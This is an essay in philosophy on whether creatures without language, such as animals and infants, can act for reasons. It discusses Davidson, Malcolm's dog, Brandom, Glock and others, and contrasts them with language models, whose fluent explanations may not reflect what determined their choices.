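# Acting for Reasons Without Language: Animals, Infants and Language Models

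## What it is to act for a reason, and why language seemed necessary

To act for a reason is to do something because of a consideration that favours doing it. Someone who runs out of a building because it is on fire acts for a reason, whereas someone whom firefighters carry out unconscious does not act at all. Philosophers have mostly studied adult humans, who can usually say why they did what they did. They have long disagreed about whether creatures without language, such as animals and young children, can act for reasons too. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the opposite case, because they produce reasons fluently but it is uncertain whether their choices depend on those reasons.

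*Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* (Niederl and Virányi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Krachun and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between a box with a small grape and a box with a big one. The chimpanzees first saw which box held which grape. Then a magnifying lens made the small grape look big, and a minimising lens made the big grape look small. After a few disappointing choices, the chimpanzees began to take the grape that looked small, and so got the big one. They did not say why they chose it. Perhaps they understood that looks were misleading here, but Niederl and Virányi think that a simple rule learned from the earlier disappointments would have led to the same choices.

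Suppose someone asks a language model to choose between two flats to rent and to explain its choice. It will cite the shorter commute and the better light. These may be excellent reasons for taking the flat, but they may have had no part in the choice. The model could have chosen whichever flat came first in the list. Unlike the chimpanzee, which makes a good choice without explaining it, the model gives an explanation that may or may not be true of its choice.

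### Three kinds of reason

Suppose Anna takes an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is a *normative reason* for her to take it, a fact that counts in favour of doing so. It is also her *motivating reason*, the consideration for which she acts. An *explanatory reason* is anything that explains why she takes the umbrella, such as hearing drops on the window, believing that it is raining, or having had the habit drilled into her by her mother.

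The three can differ. If the drops came from a neighbour's sprinkler and the sky is clear, Anna has no normative reason for her action. She still acts on the supposed fact that it is raining, and the fact that she believes it explains her action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws the same distinctions with Shakespeare's Othello, who kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never took place.

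Explanatory reasons also include causes that the agent never considered. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of a man who misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping is a reason why he missed it, but he did not miss it for that reason, because he never treated having overslept as a point in favour of staying away. If he goes to his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, however, he is acting on that consideration. Sandis draws this distinction with machines in mind. Facts about a robot's program and surroundings can explain why it moved as it did without settling whether it acted on anything it took to favour the movement.

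An agent's behaviour can fit a normative reason even if the agent doesn't act for that reason. Birds carefully choose moss and grass and weave them into a nest, and there is good reason to build one, since the eggs and chicks will need it. But Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, questions whether a bird in its first breeding season has any idea what the nest is for. If it doesn't, the chicks' need explains, through evolution, why birds of this kind build nests, but it is not the reason for which this bird builds one.

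An agent can know of a good reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may be moved by only one of them. Donald Davidson's influential 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" uses this possibility to argue that the reason for which someone acts must be a cause of the action. Even if Davidson is wrong about causes, the example shows that we can't tell which considerations an agent acted on just from knowing which ones the agent accepts.

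Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, compares two accounts of what makes a consideration the agent's reason. In the paper's example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. His reason might be that Sarah loves lilies, or that she likes being given flowers even though she hates lilies. Mentalists, as Butterfill calls them, hold that Ashwin's state of mind determines which it is, so Sarah's love of lilies is his reason if he acts on the belief that she loves them. Teleologists look to what the action is for and the conditions under which it works. On Ruth Millikan's version, which Butterfill simplifies, Ashwin buys lilies now because buying lilies has cheered people up before, and it did so partly because those people liked lilies. Sarah's liking them is therefore a condition for his action to succeed in the normal way, and that makes it his reason. Animals would meet the teleological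 test much more easily, since it does not start from what the agent thinks. Butterfill thinks the two camps have described different kinds of action.

### Mental states or facts

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a motivating reason is. Davidson took it to be a pair of mental states, a belief and a "pro-attitude" (roughly, a desire), which together cause the action in the right way. Philosophers call this view psychologism or subjectivism. On the rival view, called objectivism or factualism, the reasons for which agents act are facts or states of affairs. *Can affordances be reasons* (2023) illustrates the difference with a trip to the fridge. For a subjectivist, my reason for going there is my desire for a drink together with my belief that I will find one, whereas for an objectivist it is the fact that there is something to drink in the fridge.

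Psychologism is attractive because a fact that nobody has noticed moves nobody, and the contents of the fridge will not move a person who does not want a drink. Objectivists answer that these mental states may be needed for acting on a reason without being the reason. When Othello makes up his mind, he thinks about Desdemona and what she has done, not about his own beliefs. Hans-Johann Glock, a philosopher who has defended animal agency in a series of papers, argues similarly that the weather, not my state of mind, makes taking an umbrella seem a good idea to me, as Keil reports in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*. Jonathan Dancy argues more formally that, since it must be possible to act for a good reason, a motivating reason has to be the kind of thing that can favour an action. Facts can favour actions, but a mental state is not a fact, so on Dancy's view psychologism would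 make it impossible ever to act for a good reason.

Objectivists have trouble explaining actions based on mistakes. Othello cannot have acted on the fact that Desdemona was unfaithful, because she wasn't. Some objectivists reply that he acted on a merely apparent reason. Other critics of psychologism allow a false proposition to be a reason, so they must accept odd sentences such as "his reason was that the shop was about to close, but it wasn't". Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes psychologism as a minority view.

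The choice between these views matters for animals because many philosophers doubt that animals have beliefs. If a reason consists of a belief and a desire, that doubt also applies to whether animals have reasons. If a dog's reason can instead be the fact that there is food in the left-hand box, the dog may need only some way of being guided by that fact. Glock therefore thinks that objectivism removes an important obstacle to saying that animals act for reasons. Keil disagrees. Glock has to add that agents act in the light of facts as they see them, and Keil argues that this makes the two theories nearly the same, so that neither helps the case for animals. Objectivism may allow that animals can act for reasons, but it does not by itself show that any do. Alvarez, for example, defends the view that all reasons are facts and is also among the leading sceptics about whether animals respond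 to facts as reasons.

### Lingualism and its denial

Language seemed necessary partly because of how philosophers identify intentional action. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe did so using the question "Why?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* gives the example of someone who is asked why they are chopping nuts and answers that they are making a salad. If reasons are what people offer in reply to such questions, it is easy to conclude that a creature that cannot reply has none. Steward notes that although it seems natural to think a cow runs at a dog because she wants to protect her calf, nobody can ask her for a justification or an excuse, or show her that there was a better way to do it.

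*Lingualism* is Glock's name for the view that higher mental capacities, including the capacity to act for reasons, require language. He defines lingualists as holding this view on conceptual grounds, before looking at any experiments. Glock's *Animal Minds* makes clear that "language" means a public language such as English, not the inner code or "language of thought" that some cognitive scientists postulate. An ape whose brain manipulated such inner symbols would still count as an animal without language. Davidson is the best-known lingualist. Keil objects that a follower of Davidson need not rely on conceptual grounds, and could instead argue that behaviour alone is never enough evidence, by appealing to Morgan's canon, the rule in animal psychology against crediting an animal with a higher capacity where a lower one would explain what it does.

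Those who reject lingualism differ in what they claim for animals. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) takes the middle position that animals can have thoughts, but only simple ones. In *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals*, Glock (2019) claims that higher animals can act intelligently, intentionally and for reasons. Hurley (2003), in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an animal can have reasons in one context that it cannot carry over to others, provided its behaviour meets two conditions on flexibility and error. Neither claims that animals' abilities match those of people. Glock distinguishes acting for reasons from reflecting on them, and he grants even the former only to animals whose behaviour adapts to changing circumstances.

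### Acting for reasons, responding to them as reasons, and stating them

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a creature acts for reasons at all, whether it responds to them *as* reasons (that is, grasps that they favour what it does), and whether it can state them.

On Niederl and Virányi's definition, an agent responds to a reason for an act as a reason if it cognises the reason as favouring the act and, because of this, does the act or tries to. The agent need not apply the concept of favouring explicitly, which hardly any adult does. For their purposes, it is enough that the facts attract the agent, in a competent way, towards the acts they favour. Alvarez requires a capacity for some sort of normative or evaluative thinking, and doubts that we could ever distinguish an animal that responds to a fact as favouring something from one that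 merely responds to the fact.

People often act without this kind of grasp themselves. In Butterfill's example, we see that the last bus is about to leave and start running. We may have no view on whether we ran to reach the bus before it left or so that the driver would see us and wait. The run had a purpose and there were reasons for it, but we need not have been aware of them as our reasons. Butterfill thought in 2001 that infants, dogs and rats act with a purpose in this way and show no sign of reflecting on reasons. But he uses "acting for reasons" only for cases with this awareness, while Glock and Hurley use it more widely, so he may not disagree with them even where he seems to.

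Some philosophers would not separate the first two questions. According to the thesis known as the guise of reasons, nobody acts for a reason without taking something to count in favour of the action. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing to be said for doing it. The man does not seem to be acting for a reason. Critics of the thesis cite animals and young children as counterexamples, but these will not persuade anyone who already doubts that animals and young children act for reasons. Whether the thesis excludes them depends partly on what "taking" involves. If it means believing that something is a reason, a creature without the concept of a reason cannot do it. If it is closer to perception, so that the act just looks worth doing, a creature need not have the concept.

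Stating a reason is different again. Adults sometimes act for reasons they cannot at first fully explain. Butterfill describes a woman, Ayesha, who surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss was for but not why a kiss should console him, and at first she can explain herself only by reconstructing a story, as she would for somebody else. A speaker can also give a good reason that she did not act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugar because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She could give parliament an entirely true speech about child obesity without stating her reason.

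### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast amount of text. It writes by producing one fragment, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. After this first training, the model can plausibly continue almost any text but is not yet a helpful assistant, so developers train it further. People or other models rate its answers, or a program checks those that can be checked, such as sums or code, and the training adjusts the numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the model explains a choice, the explanation can score well because it is clear and sensible, whether or not it matches the computation that produced the choice. Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. The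 model computes its answer partly from this text, so the reasoning can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. The reasoning can also leave out other things that affected the answer.

A language model plainly engages in *reason-giving*, if that means producing statements that present considerations as the reasons for a choice. An explanation is *faithful* when it names the factors that determined the choice. Fluency is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. Even a faithful explanation would not settle Sandis's question, because what determined the choice might, like oversleeping, explain what happened without being a reason for which the model acted.

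## A dog barking up the wrong tree: whether belief and reasons need language

Norman Malcolm's paper "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972) contains a story about a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak tree, but at the last moment it swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve and runs on to the oak, where it rears up, scratches at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Malcolm believed they would almost certainly be right, and that they have exactly the kind of evidence such a claim requires.

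The story is useful because the dog makes a mistake. The cat is in the maple, so its position can't by itself explain why the dog is barking at the oak. To explain that, we seem to need the dog's own view of where the cat is. If the dog has such a view and wants to catch the cat, it seems to have a reason for being at the oak, much as Othello had a reason for what he did, although both have the facts wrong.

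Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), denied that the dog has any such view. He counted a creature as rational if it has *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, hoping, fearing or intending that something is so. He explained both intentions and reasons for acting by beliefs and desires, so on his view a dog without beliefs has no intentions and does not go to the oak for a reason. He still saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts than to creatures with them.

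### Whether a dog can have one belief without many others

Davidson begins by asking what exactly the dog believes. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? If the cat climbed the same oak during the last chase, does the dog think that the cat went up the same tree as last time? Davidson finds it hard to make sense of these questions about a dog. They usually make sense about people, because a person can believe something about a thing under one description and not under another. Roskies's *Davidson on Believers* (2015) uses the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is a hero but may not believe that Clark Kent is, even though they are the same man. If we can't draw such distinctions for the dog, Davidson doubts that we are ascribing a belief to it at all.

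A defender of the dog could say only that there is a certain oak which the dog believes the cat went up. This avoids having to find the dog's own description of the oak. Davidson replies that the dog must still pick the oak out somehow, perhaps as a tree. But to have the concept of a tree, it would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, that they need soil and water, that they have leaves or needles, and that they burn. He thinks there couldn't be a fixed list of these beliefs, but he argues that if a creature had none of them, nothing would make its belief a belief about a *tree*. The same applies to the concept of a cat. On this view, known as holism about belief, a thought's identity depends partly on its logical connections with many others, so a creature can't have just one.

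One worry is that our words for the dog's belief are too precise. They may well be, but it doesn't follow that the dog believes nothing. Roskies points out that it would be a fallacy to argue that beliefs need language because beliefs and sentences both have definite contents. The argument would work only if language alone could have definite contents.

There is also some evidence that descriptions matter to animals. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent imagines a lion faced with meat that someone has poisoned. The lion wants to eat the meat but does not want to eat the poison, although the meat is the poison. We can tell this from what lions generally pursue and avoid. We could try something similar with Malcolm's dog. If the dog ran to the same oak during the next chase, before the cat had chosen a direction, "the tree where the cat went last time" would be a better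 description of what it had in mind than "the oldest tree in sight".

The other worry, about the network of beliefs, is harder to answer, but it isn't clear how large the network has to be. A dog that has lived with trees and cats may expect that trees stay where they are, that cats climb them, and that it can't follow. It presumably has no opinion about soil and water, but a three-year-old may not have one either, and we readily say that a three-year-old thinks the cat is in the tree. Davidson needs a reason why only a network as rich as a speaker's will do, and he admits that he has not yet given one. He thinks these considerations suggest that there can hardly be much thought without language, but do not prove that there can be none.

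An obvious reply is that ascribing beliefs and desires to animals lets us explain and sometimes predict what they do, and we have no other practical general method. Davidson compares this with someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and watches one follow an aeroplane. The observer might have no better explanation than that the missile wants to destroy the plane and believes it can do so by turning as it does. The observer would be justified in thinking this, but wrong. We have a better explanation because we know that people who wanted to destroy planes built the missile to move that way.

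The missile example shows that a useful explanation in terms of beliefs can be false. But Davidson concedes that animals' behaviour is far more varied than a missile's and more like ours, and that often nobody has a better explanation of it. So the comparison does not show that the dog, like the missile, lacks beliefs. To show that, Davidson has to find something that thought requires and only language can provide.

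### Surprise, and the concept of belief

Davidson puts the word "argument" in quotation marks when he introduces the rest of his case, and he says that readers could question it at several points. Roskies sets it out as follows:

- A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
- A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
- A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
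- So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has language.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and few people would quarrel with the premise that hoping, fearing and wanting depend on having some beliefs. The argument depends mainly on the claim that a believer must have the *concept* of belief, as a comparison with Malcolm shows. Malcolm, who agreed with Davidson about a good deal, distinguished a dog's simply thinking that the cat is in the oak from its having the thought that the cat is there, which would involve being aware of its own awareness. He accepted that only creatures with language could have such thoughts. He could therefore have granted Davidson that the concept of belief needs language and still have said that his dog had a belief.

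Davidson supports the claim by considering surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, and I am surprised when I empty the pocket and find no coin. If I had believed nothing about the coin beforehand, something might still have startled me, but I could not have been surprised in this way. Davidson thinks that, besides changing my belief, I have to be aware of a contrast between what I believed and what I now believe. I therefore have to think that my earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson then claims that a creature needs a stock of beliefs to have any at all, and that no creature could have such a stock without being open to surprises of this kind.

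Davidson was willing to look for surprise in creatures that do not speak. Donald Weiss had invented Arthur, a superdog from another planet who lives alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur finds a shiny piece of metal, heats it in his fire and tries to hammer it into shape, but it will not bend. He tries again more slowly and fails. He paces about, sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thought this would be strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his beliefs. Davidson complained that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements assumed what he wanted to prove, but he agreed that surprise was the right thing to look for, because if Arthur really was surprised, he had beliefs and reflective thoughts as well.

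Roskies argues that there is plenty of evidence of surprise without language. In many experiments, infants who cannot yet talk look longer at events that do not fit what they saw before, and psychologists treat the longer look as a sign that the infant expected something else. If that is surprise, surprise does not need language, and Davidson's argument fails by his own test.

The infant's longer look shows that it registered a mismatch between what it expected and what it saw, but not that it thought "I was wrong". Davidson can therefore say that the infant was startled or interested, but not surprised in his sense. If he does, though, it is much less obvious that every believer must be capable of surprise. Suppose Malcolm's dog drops down from the oak when it hears the cat in the maple, then runs over and barks up the maple instead. It was set to find the cat in one tree and is now set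 to find it in the other. Perhaps it never has the further thought that its earlier belief was false. Davidson needs to explain why lacking that thought would mean the dog had no earlier belief. His coin example doesn't help, because the person in it is an adult who already has the concept of belief.

Murphy's lecture notes, *Donald Davidson*, may give a better case for the claim. The hammer orchid has a lip that resembles a female wasp, and male wasps try to mate with it. Whether the wasp has made a mistake depends on its aim. If it was trying to produce young, it has failed, but if it was only trying to copulate, it may have succeeded. Nothing about the wasp settles which aim it had. A man who mistook a plant for a woman, however, could discover his error, so in a clear sense he had believed something false. Murphy concludes that the wasp has no belief and simply behaves as it does.

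The example does show that something must make an act a mistake from the creature's own point of view. But a creature might meet that condition by correcting what it does, without having any concept of a mistake. The dog that moves to the maple corrects itself, and the wasp does not. Okrent says that wasps and plants have goals but not reasons, and he credits animals with beliefs and desires only if they can respond flexibly to new conditions and correct their mistaken actions. Hurley's condition is that an act can be the wrong means to one end, and not simply the right means to another. This also requires that an animal can err, but not that it can think about error.

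Roskies also objects that "the concept of belief" can mean several things. It could mean the ability to understand that someone else has a false belief. Children pass the traditional tests of this ability only at about four, roughly two years after they begin to talk well about what they want and think. If believing requires this ability, talkative three-year-olds have no beliefs, which is absurd. Some newer experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak, but if so, the concept doesn't need language. Alternatively, Davidson might mean only a grasp of the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. This is a more plausible requirement for having beliefs, but it is less plausible that it depends on speech. Roskies concludes that the premises all seem true only if the phrase changes meaning from one to the next.

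She thinks the weaker meaning is closer to what Davidson intended, and his text supports her. He says that having the concept of belief means having the concept of a state that may be true or false, and so having some idea of a reality independent of one's beliefs. He still has to show that only creatures with language can have that idea.

### Whether only speakers can tell truth from belief

Davidson allows that a creature without language could tell colours, tastes, sounds and shapes apart. It could also learn, change its behaviour to get more food, and "generalise" by treating new stimuli as it had treated old ones. But he thinks none of this would show that it could distinguish what it believed from what was the case.

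Talking with someone is enough to show that you have the concept of objective truth. If you tell me that the cat is in the maple and I say that it is in the oak, we disagree. This requires that we are talking about the same cat and accept that at most one of us is right, so each of us must have the idea of a shared world that either of us can be wrong about. But Davidson also needs to show that language is the only way to get this concept, and he says that he does not know how. He adds only that he has no idea how else anyone could arrive at it.

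Davidson offers an analogy instead of a proof. A person fixed to one spot could tell in which direction things lay but not how far away they were. By moving, the person could look at a thing from two places and work out its distance by triangulation, as surveyors do. Davidson suggests that our sense of objectivity comes from a similar triangle, in which two creatures each respond to the same object and to each other, with language forming the line between the creatures.

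Murphy's notes illustrate this with two monkeys of a species that lions often kill. Each monkey screams when it sees a lion, and each has learned to climb a tree when it hears the other scream. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other now has an example of a mistake, because its companion has given the gazelle response to a lion. A monkey living alone could also fail to recognise a lion, and would suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could never think that it had made a mistake.

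The monkey example makes the idea easier to accept, but it also makes it harder to see why language is needed. The second monkey has to notice its companion's response and see that it doesn't suit the lion, but neither monkey has to say anything. Roskies likewise objects that triangulation doesn't seem to require speech, since acting together or communicating in some simpler way might be enough. She also argues that I can't triangulate with another creature unless I already take it to be part of the world outside me, and so already have the idea that triangulation was supposed to give me. Davidson might answer that triangulation and this idea develop together, but then it is even less clear why they can't develop before language.

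So even someone who accepts the doubtful claim that believers need the concept of belief need not accept lingualism. The analogy shows at most that a creature needs company to have beliefs. Davidson concludes that rationality is a social trait and that only those who communicate in language have it, but a pack of dogs might meet the social requirement without language.

### Brandom and Stoecker on giving reasons

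Robert Brandom reaches a similar conclusion without relying on surprise. He starts from the social practice of making claims and of asking for and giving reasons. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), in a passage Okrent quotes, he writes that actions are performances for which it is appropriate to offer reasons, and that "offering a reason is making an assertion".

Brandom illustrates what an assertion involves with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any person. But when a person says that a thing is red, she commits herself to its being coloured and rules out its being green, and others can ask her how she knows. For the parrot, nothing follows from "red" and nothing conflicts with it, so it doesn't understand what it is saying and is not really reporting anything. Reliability alone is easy to find, as Okrent also notes, since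 an iron bar rusts in response to water vapour more dependably than a lion responds to a buffalo. On Brandom's view, understanding a claim means knowing what it implies and what would support it. The parrot fails this test. A language model can at least produce sentences stating what a claim implies and what would support it, but it might or might not pass.

On this view, the dog's bark in Malcolm's story isn't a claim that the cat is in the oak, and nobody can ask the dog to defend it. When the people at the window say the dog is barking there because it thinks the cat is in the tree, they are the ones making an assertion and offering a reason. They treat the dog as if it could offer that reason itself. Brandom therefore says the dog's beliefs and desires are only "derivative".

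Okrent separates two arguments that someone could take from this. The shorter one is that actions are things for which it is appropriate to offer reasons, and only speakers can offer reasons, so only speakers can act. This doesn't follow, because it can be appropriate to offer a reason even if nobody offers it. Okrent's dog drops a chewy toy at his feet and nuzzles him until he throws it. It is appropriate to explain this by saying that the dog wants to play fetch and believes that nuzzling will get Okrent to play, and the dog doesn't have to offer that reason itself. Okrent compares being an action with being pleasant. Perhaps a thing is pleasant because it would give pleasure to creatures like us. A being that knew nothing about creatures like us could not then understand what "pleasant" meant, but things could still be pleasant if we did not exist. Similarly, a creature without language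 might be unable to understand what an action is and still be able to act.

The longer argument is better, and Okrent traces it to Kant, who held that only a rational being can act according to its *idea* of a law. To act for a reason, on this view, is to accept a rule about what one ought to do and to act because one accepts it. A creature can accept a rule only if it can state the rule to itself, which requires language. The dog can't state any rule, so it never acts for a reason, however sensible its behaviour looks.

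Whether this works depends on whether acting for a reason is acting on a rule that one accepts. Okrent thinks there is an older and more basic way of acting for a reason, which he finds in Aristotle. His example is a lion hunting a buffalo. If she perceives that the buffalo is upwind of her, she crouches in the long grass. If she perceives that it is downwind, she doesn't crouch, but may circle round it. If she is sleepy or has just eaten, she may do nothing. She is unlike the iron bar or the trained parrot because what she does depends on her goal and on where she takes the buffalo to be. The buffalo's position gives her a reason to crouch, and she can act for that reason without noticing that she has it.

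Brandom could insist that this is still just a complicated pattern of responses, but then he would have to explain what a rule adds in simple cases. A person who crouches behind a wall to hide from a friend does not usually consult a principle about hiding. She could state one if we asked her, and for Brandom that ability matters a great deal. It is less clear why she would need that ability in order to crouch for a reason.

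Ralf Stoecker defends a view of this kind in *Why Animals Can't Act* (2009), where he writes, "Strictly speaking, there is no animal action, only behaviour". He adds that in a less strict sense animals do of course act. Keil (2021), who quotes both remarks, comments that Stoecker and Aristotle both answer yes and no to the question whether animals can act.

That answer makes the dispute look like one about a word. Steward, replying in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry*, argued that we can't simply choose a definition of agency and then see whether animals fit it. According to the developmental evidence she cites, young children have a basic concept of an agent before they have proper concepts of belief and desire. If that is right, our ordinary idea of an agent was never the idea of someone who acts on beliefs and can argue about them. A concept acquired early can be crude. Children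 may count whales as fish, for example, but biologists can explain what the stricter classification gets right and the children's misses. Someone who says that Malcolm's dog didn't strictly do anything at the oak should be able to explain what a stricter concept of action gets right. The most likely explanations appeal to the requirements about belief and rules that Davidson and Brandom have not managed to establish.

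### Glock's case for animals

Glock (2009) argued in *Can animals act for reasons?* that animals can act for reasons in several senses: we can explain their behaviour by their intentions, they can act in the light of reasons if reasons are facts, and they can deliberate. Ten years later, he built up the case from simpler abilities in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals*. Niederl (2021) sets out this later argument step by step in *Practical Animal Reasoning*.

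Glock begins with behaviour, which he takes to be activity guided by perception and aimed at satisfying needs. He thinks behaviour must meet two further requirements to count as action. First, the same stimulus must be able to lead to different responses, as when a dog learns not to attack strangers. Second, the animal must represent its surroundings separately from its desires, so that it can use the same information for different purposes. Leopard frogs supposedly lack this separation. They snap at any small black spot they see, whether or not it is a fly and whether or not they are hungry. Ruth Millikan calls a state like the frog's a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, because it registers what is there and triggers the response at the same time.

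Davidson's missile seems to be like the frog, but Malcolm's dog seems different because it can chase the cat one day and ignore it another. In Niederl's example, a dog may learn that chasing a tennis ball is just as much fun as chasing the cat and doesn't end in a scolding, and so chase the ball instead. This gives Glock a difference between dogs and missiles that Davidson's comparison lacked, one that doesn't mention language and has some bearing on whether there is a belief. Hurley's conditions, which concern whether an animal's ends and means can vary independently, specify the required evidence more exactly.

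Glock then says that an animal acting to achieve a goal of its own acts with the intention of achieving it, and that in an established sense such a goal is a reason for the action. People do talk this way. If someone asks why the dog ran to the oak, "to get the cat" is a good answer. But a goal by itself is not a consideration that favours one action over another, so wanting the cat doesn't favour running to the oak over running to the maple. A reason for going to the oak must also include where the cat is, or where the dog takes it to be.

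Glock holds that reasons are facts. As Niederl reconstructs his view, an animal that perceives its surroundings perceives facts, and some of those facts are reasons, so an animal guided by what it perceives acts in the light of reasons. This is an attractive account of a dog that sees the cat go up the maple and follows it there. But the dog that goes to the oak is mistaken, and it is as awkward for an objectivist as Othello was. Glock allows for such cases by saying that an agent can also act on "potential" facts. The dog then has a reason to go to the oak only because of how things seem to it, and Davidson's question was whether things can seem a certain way to a dog. So Glock still has to show that creatures without language can have simple beliefs, and he relies on the flexibility of their behaviour to do so.

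Glock's claim about deliberation rests on similar grounds. He takes judging to be giving a deliberate answer to a question, and he describes questions as "linguistic fallout from problems". An animal can face a problem and choose among ways of dealing with it even if it can't put the problem into words. His example is a chimpanzee that uses different tools to catch ants and termites. This looks like a choice among options, but whether it is deliberation depends on how broadly the word is used. The chimpanzee may have learned which tool goes with which insect, and a pause before choosing may be no more than hesitation. The evidence would be stronger if a chimpanzee met a new problem, stopped, and then did something effective that it had never done before. Weiss's story about Arthur is so persuasive because it has this pattern, but Arthur is fictional. Glock's case depends less on this part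 than on the rest, since he holds that even animals that couldn't deliberate would be acting intentionally and not merely moving like machines.

### Acting for reasons and reflecting on them

The lingualist can grant nearly all of this and still object that animals don't act in the light of reasons. In Niederl's version of the objection, a creature can act in the light of reasons only if it can reflect on them, and it can reflect on them only if it can think of them *as* reasons and not just as facts. Thinking of them that way requires the concept of a reason, and having that concept requires language.

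Glock accepts much of this argument. He agrees that reflecting on reasons takes the concept of a reason, and that having this concept depends on some mastery of how we explain actions. Small children begin to have the concept when they can answer "why?" with "because". He rejects only the argument's first step. He argues that a creature could not develop the ability to reflect on its reasons if it did not already have reasons.

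That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that reflection comes before reasons, but it doesn't quite refute the view that we acquire the two together. Someone who says "I promise" without any idea of what it means isn't promising, so nobody makes promises before learning what a promise is. A lingualist could say the same of acting for reasons. To reply, Glock has to return to the examples and ask whether the dog's pursuit of the cat is more like promising, which exists only within a practice, or more like seeing or remembering, which we can do without having a word or a concept for it. The examples seem to favour him. When the dog runs to where it takes the cat to be, the connection between the cat's position and the running is already there, and having a word for it would not obviously change the run.

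Keil is not convinced, and he objects partly to the vocabulary. He collects phrases that Glock and another contributor to the same volume use about animals, such as "at least rudimentary kinds of" and "only in an attenuated sense". Glock and his opponents could both say that Malcolm's dog has a "rudimentary" reason for barking at the oak and still disagree about the dog. Glock would mean that it does in a simple way what people do when they act for reasons, while his opponents would mean that it does something else that looks rather similar.

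Keil acknowledges that this isn't only Glock's problem. Our words for believing and intending are made for adult humans, and everyone struggles to apply them to infants, animals or robots. He also doesn't think that gradual development settles anything. Baldness doesn't begin at a particular number of hairs, but the actor Telly Savalas was clearly bald and the mountaineer Reinhold Messner clearly isn't. Glock, who stresses how continuous we are with other animals, has to draw a line too, since he credits dogs and crows with flexible behaviour but not, say, fruit flies. Keil concludes that the question of whether animals differ from us in degree or in kind is badly defined. The sensible response is to drop "rudimentary" and list the abilities. The dog can vary what it does with what it wants, be wrong about where the cat is, and change course when it finds out, but it can't tell anyone why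 it went to the oak or consider whether going there was wise.

Keil argues that acting for reasons requires the abilities animals lack. Facts exist and people have beliefs, he says, but there are no reasons until somebody adopts something as a reason. Animals don't take part in giving and receiving reasons, and they can't represent what they believe as counting for or against an action, so he thinks it is a misuse of the phrase to say that they act for reasons. He also quotes Glock's 2009 paper against Glock's own position. There Glock wrote that acting for reasons doesn't require conscious reasoning, but depends instead on a capacity such as the ability to justify one's beliefs and actions. Dogs plainly don't have that ability.

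The quotation is a serious problem for Glock, though he offers the ability to justify as only one example of the capacities he has in mind. Keil's own argument is weaker where it moves from adopting a reason to being able to argue for it. The people in Butterfill's example ran for the bus without having to think of anything as their reason. Keil can say that they could explain themselves if asked and that a dog couldn't, but the explanation comes after the run. If a runner lost the ability to speak on reaching the bus stop, we would not conclude that she hadn't run for a reason. Keil needs to show how the ability to give reasons makes a difference to the run itself. It may make a difference in more complicated cases, such as deciding whether to change jobs, where people talk themselves into and out of things, but it is hard to see what it adds to running for a bus or after a cat.

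Niederl takes the opposite view to Keil and thinks Glock conceded too much. For Glock, having a concept means being able to classify things deliberately, recognising something as an F rather than a non-F. A chimpanzee that treats termites differently from ants, and picks its tools accordingly, has some concept of each. Niederl applies the same test to the concept of a reason. He suggests that, in the most minimal sense, regarding a fact as a reason means regarding it as what makes some action look good. He imagines a chimpanzee called Ruth who picks up the tool for termites because there are termites. If another chimpanzee were puzzled by her choice, Ruth could point to the termites. Niederl calls this "because"-behaviour. He thinks the ability to do it would be enough for Ruth to have the concept of a reason, and even to justify her choice in a minimal way, whether or not anyone ever prompted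 her to.

The weak point is that Ruth has to sort facts into those that make a tool attractive and those that don't, and her choice of tool doesn't show that she does. It shows only that she can tell termites from ants and that the termites made one tool attractive to her. She would make the same choice whether or not she sorted facts this way, and this kind of difficulty is behind Alvarez's doubt that behaviour could ever reveal an animal responding to a reason as a reason. Pointing to the termites in answer to a puzzled companion would be better evidence, but Niederl only supposes that Ruth would do it, and he grants that whether animals behave like this is an empirical question. Someone who already doubted that chimpanzees have the concept of a reason might also conclude that Glock's test for having a concept is too easy to pass.

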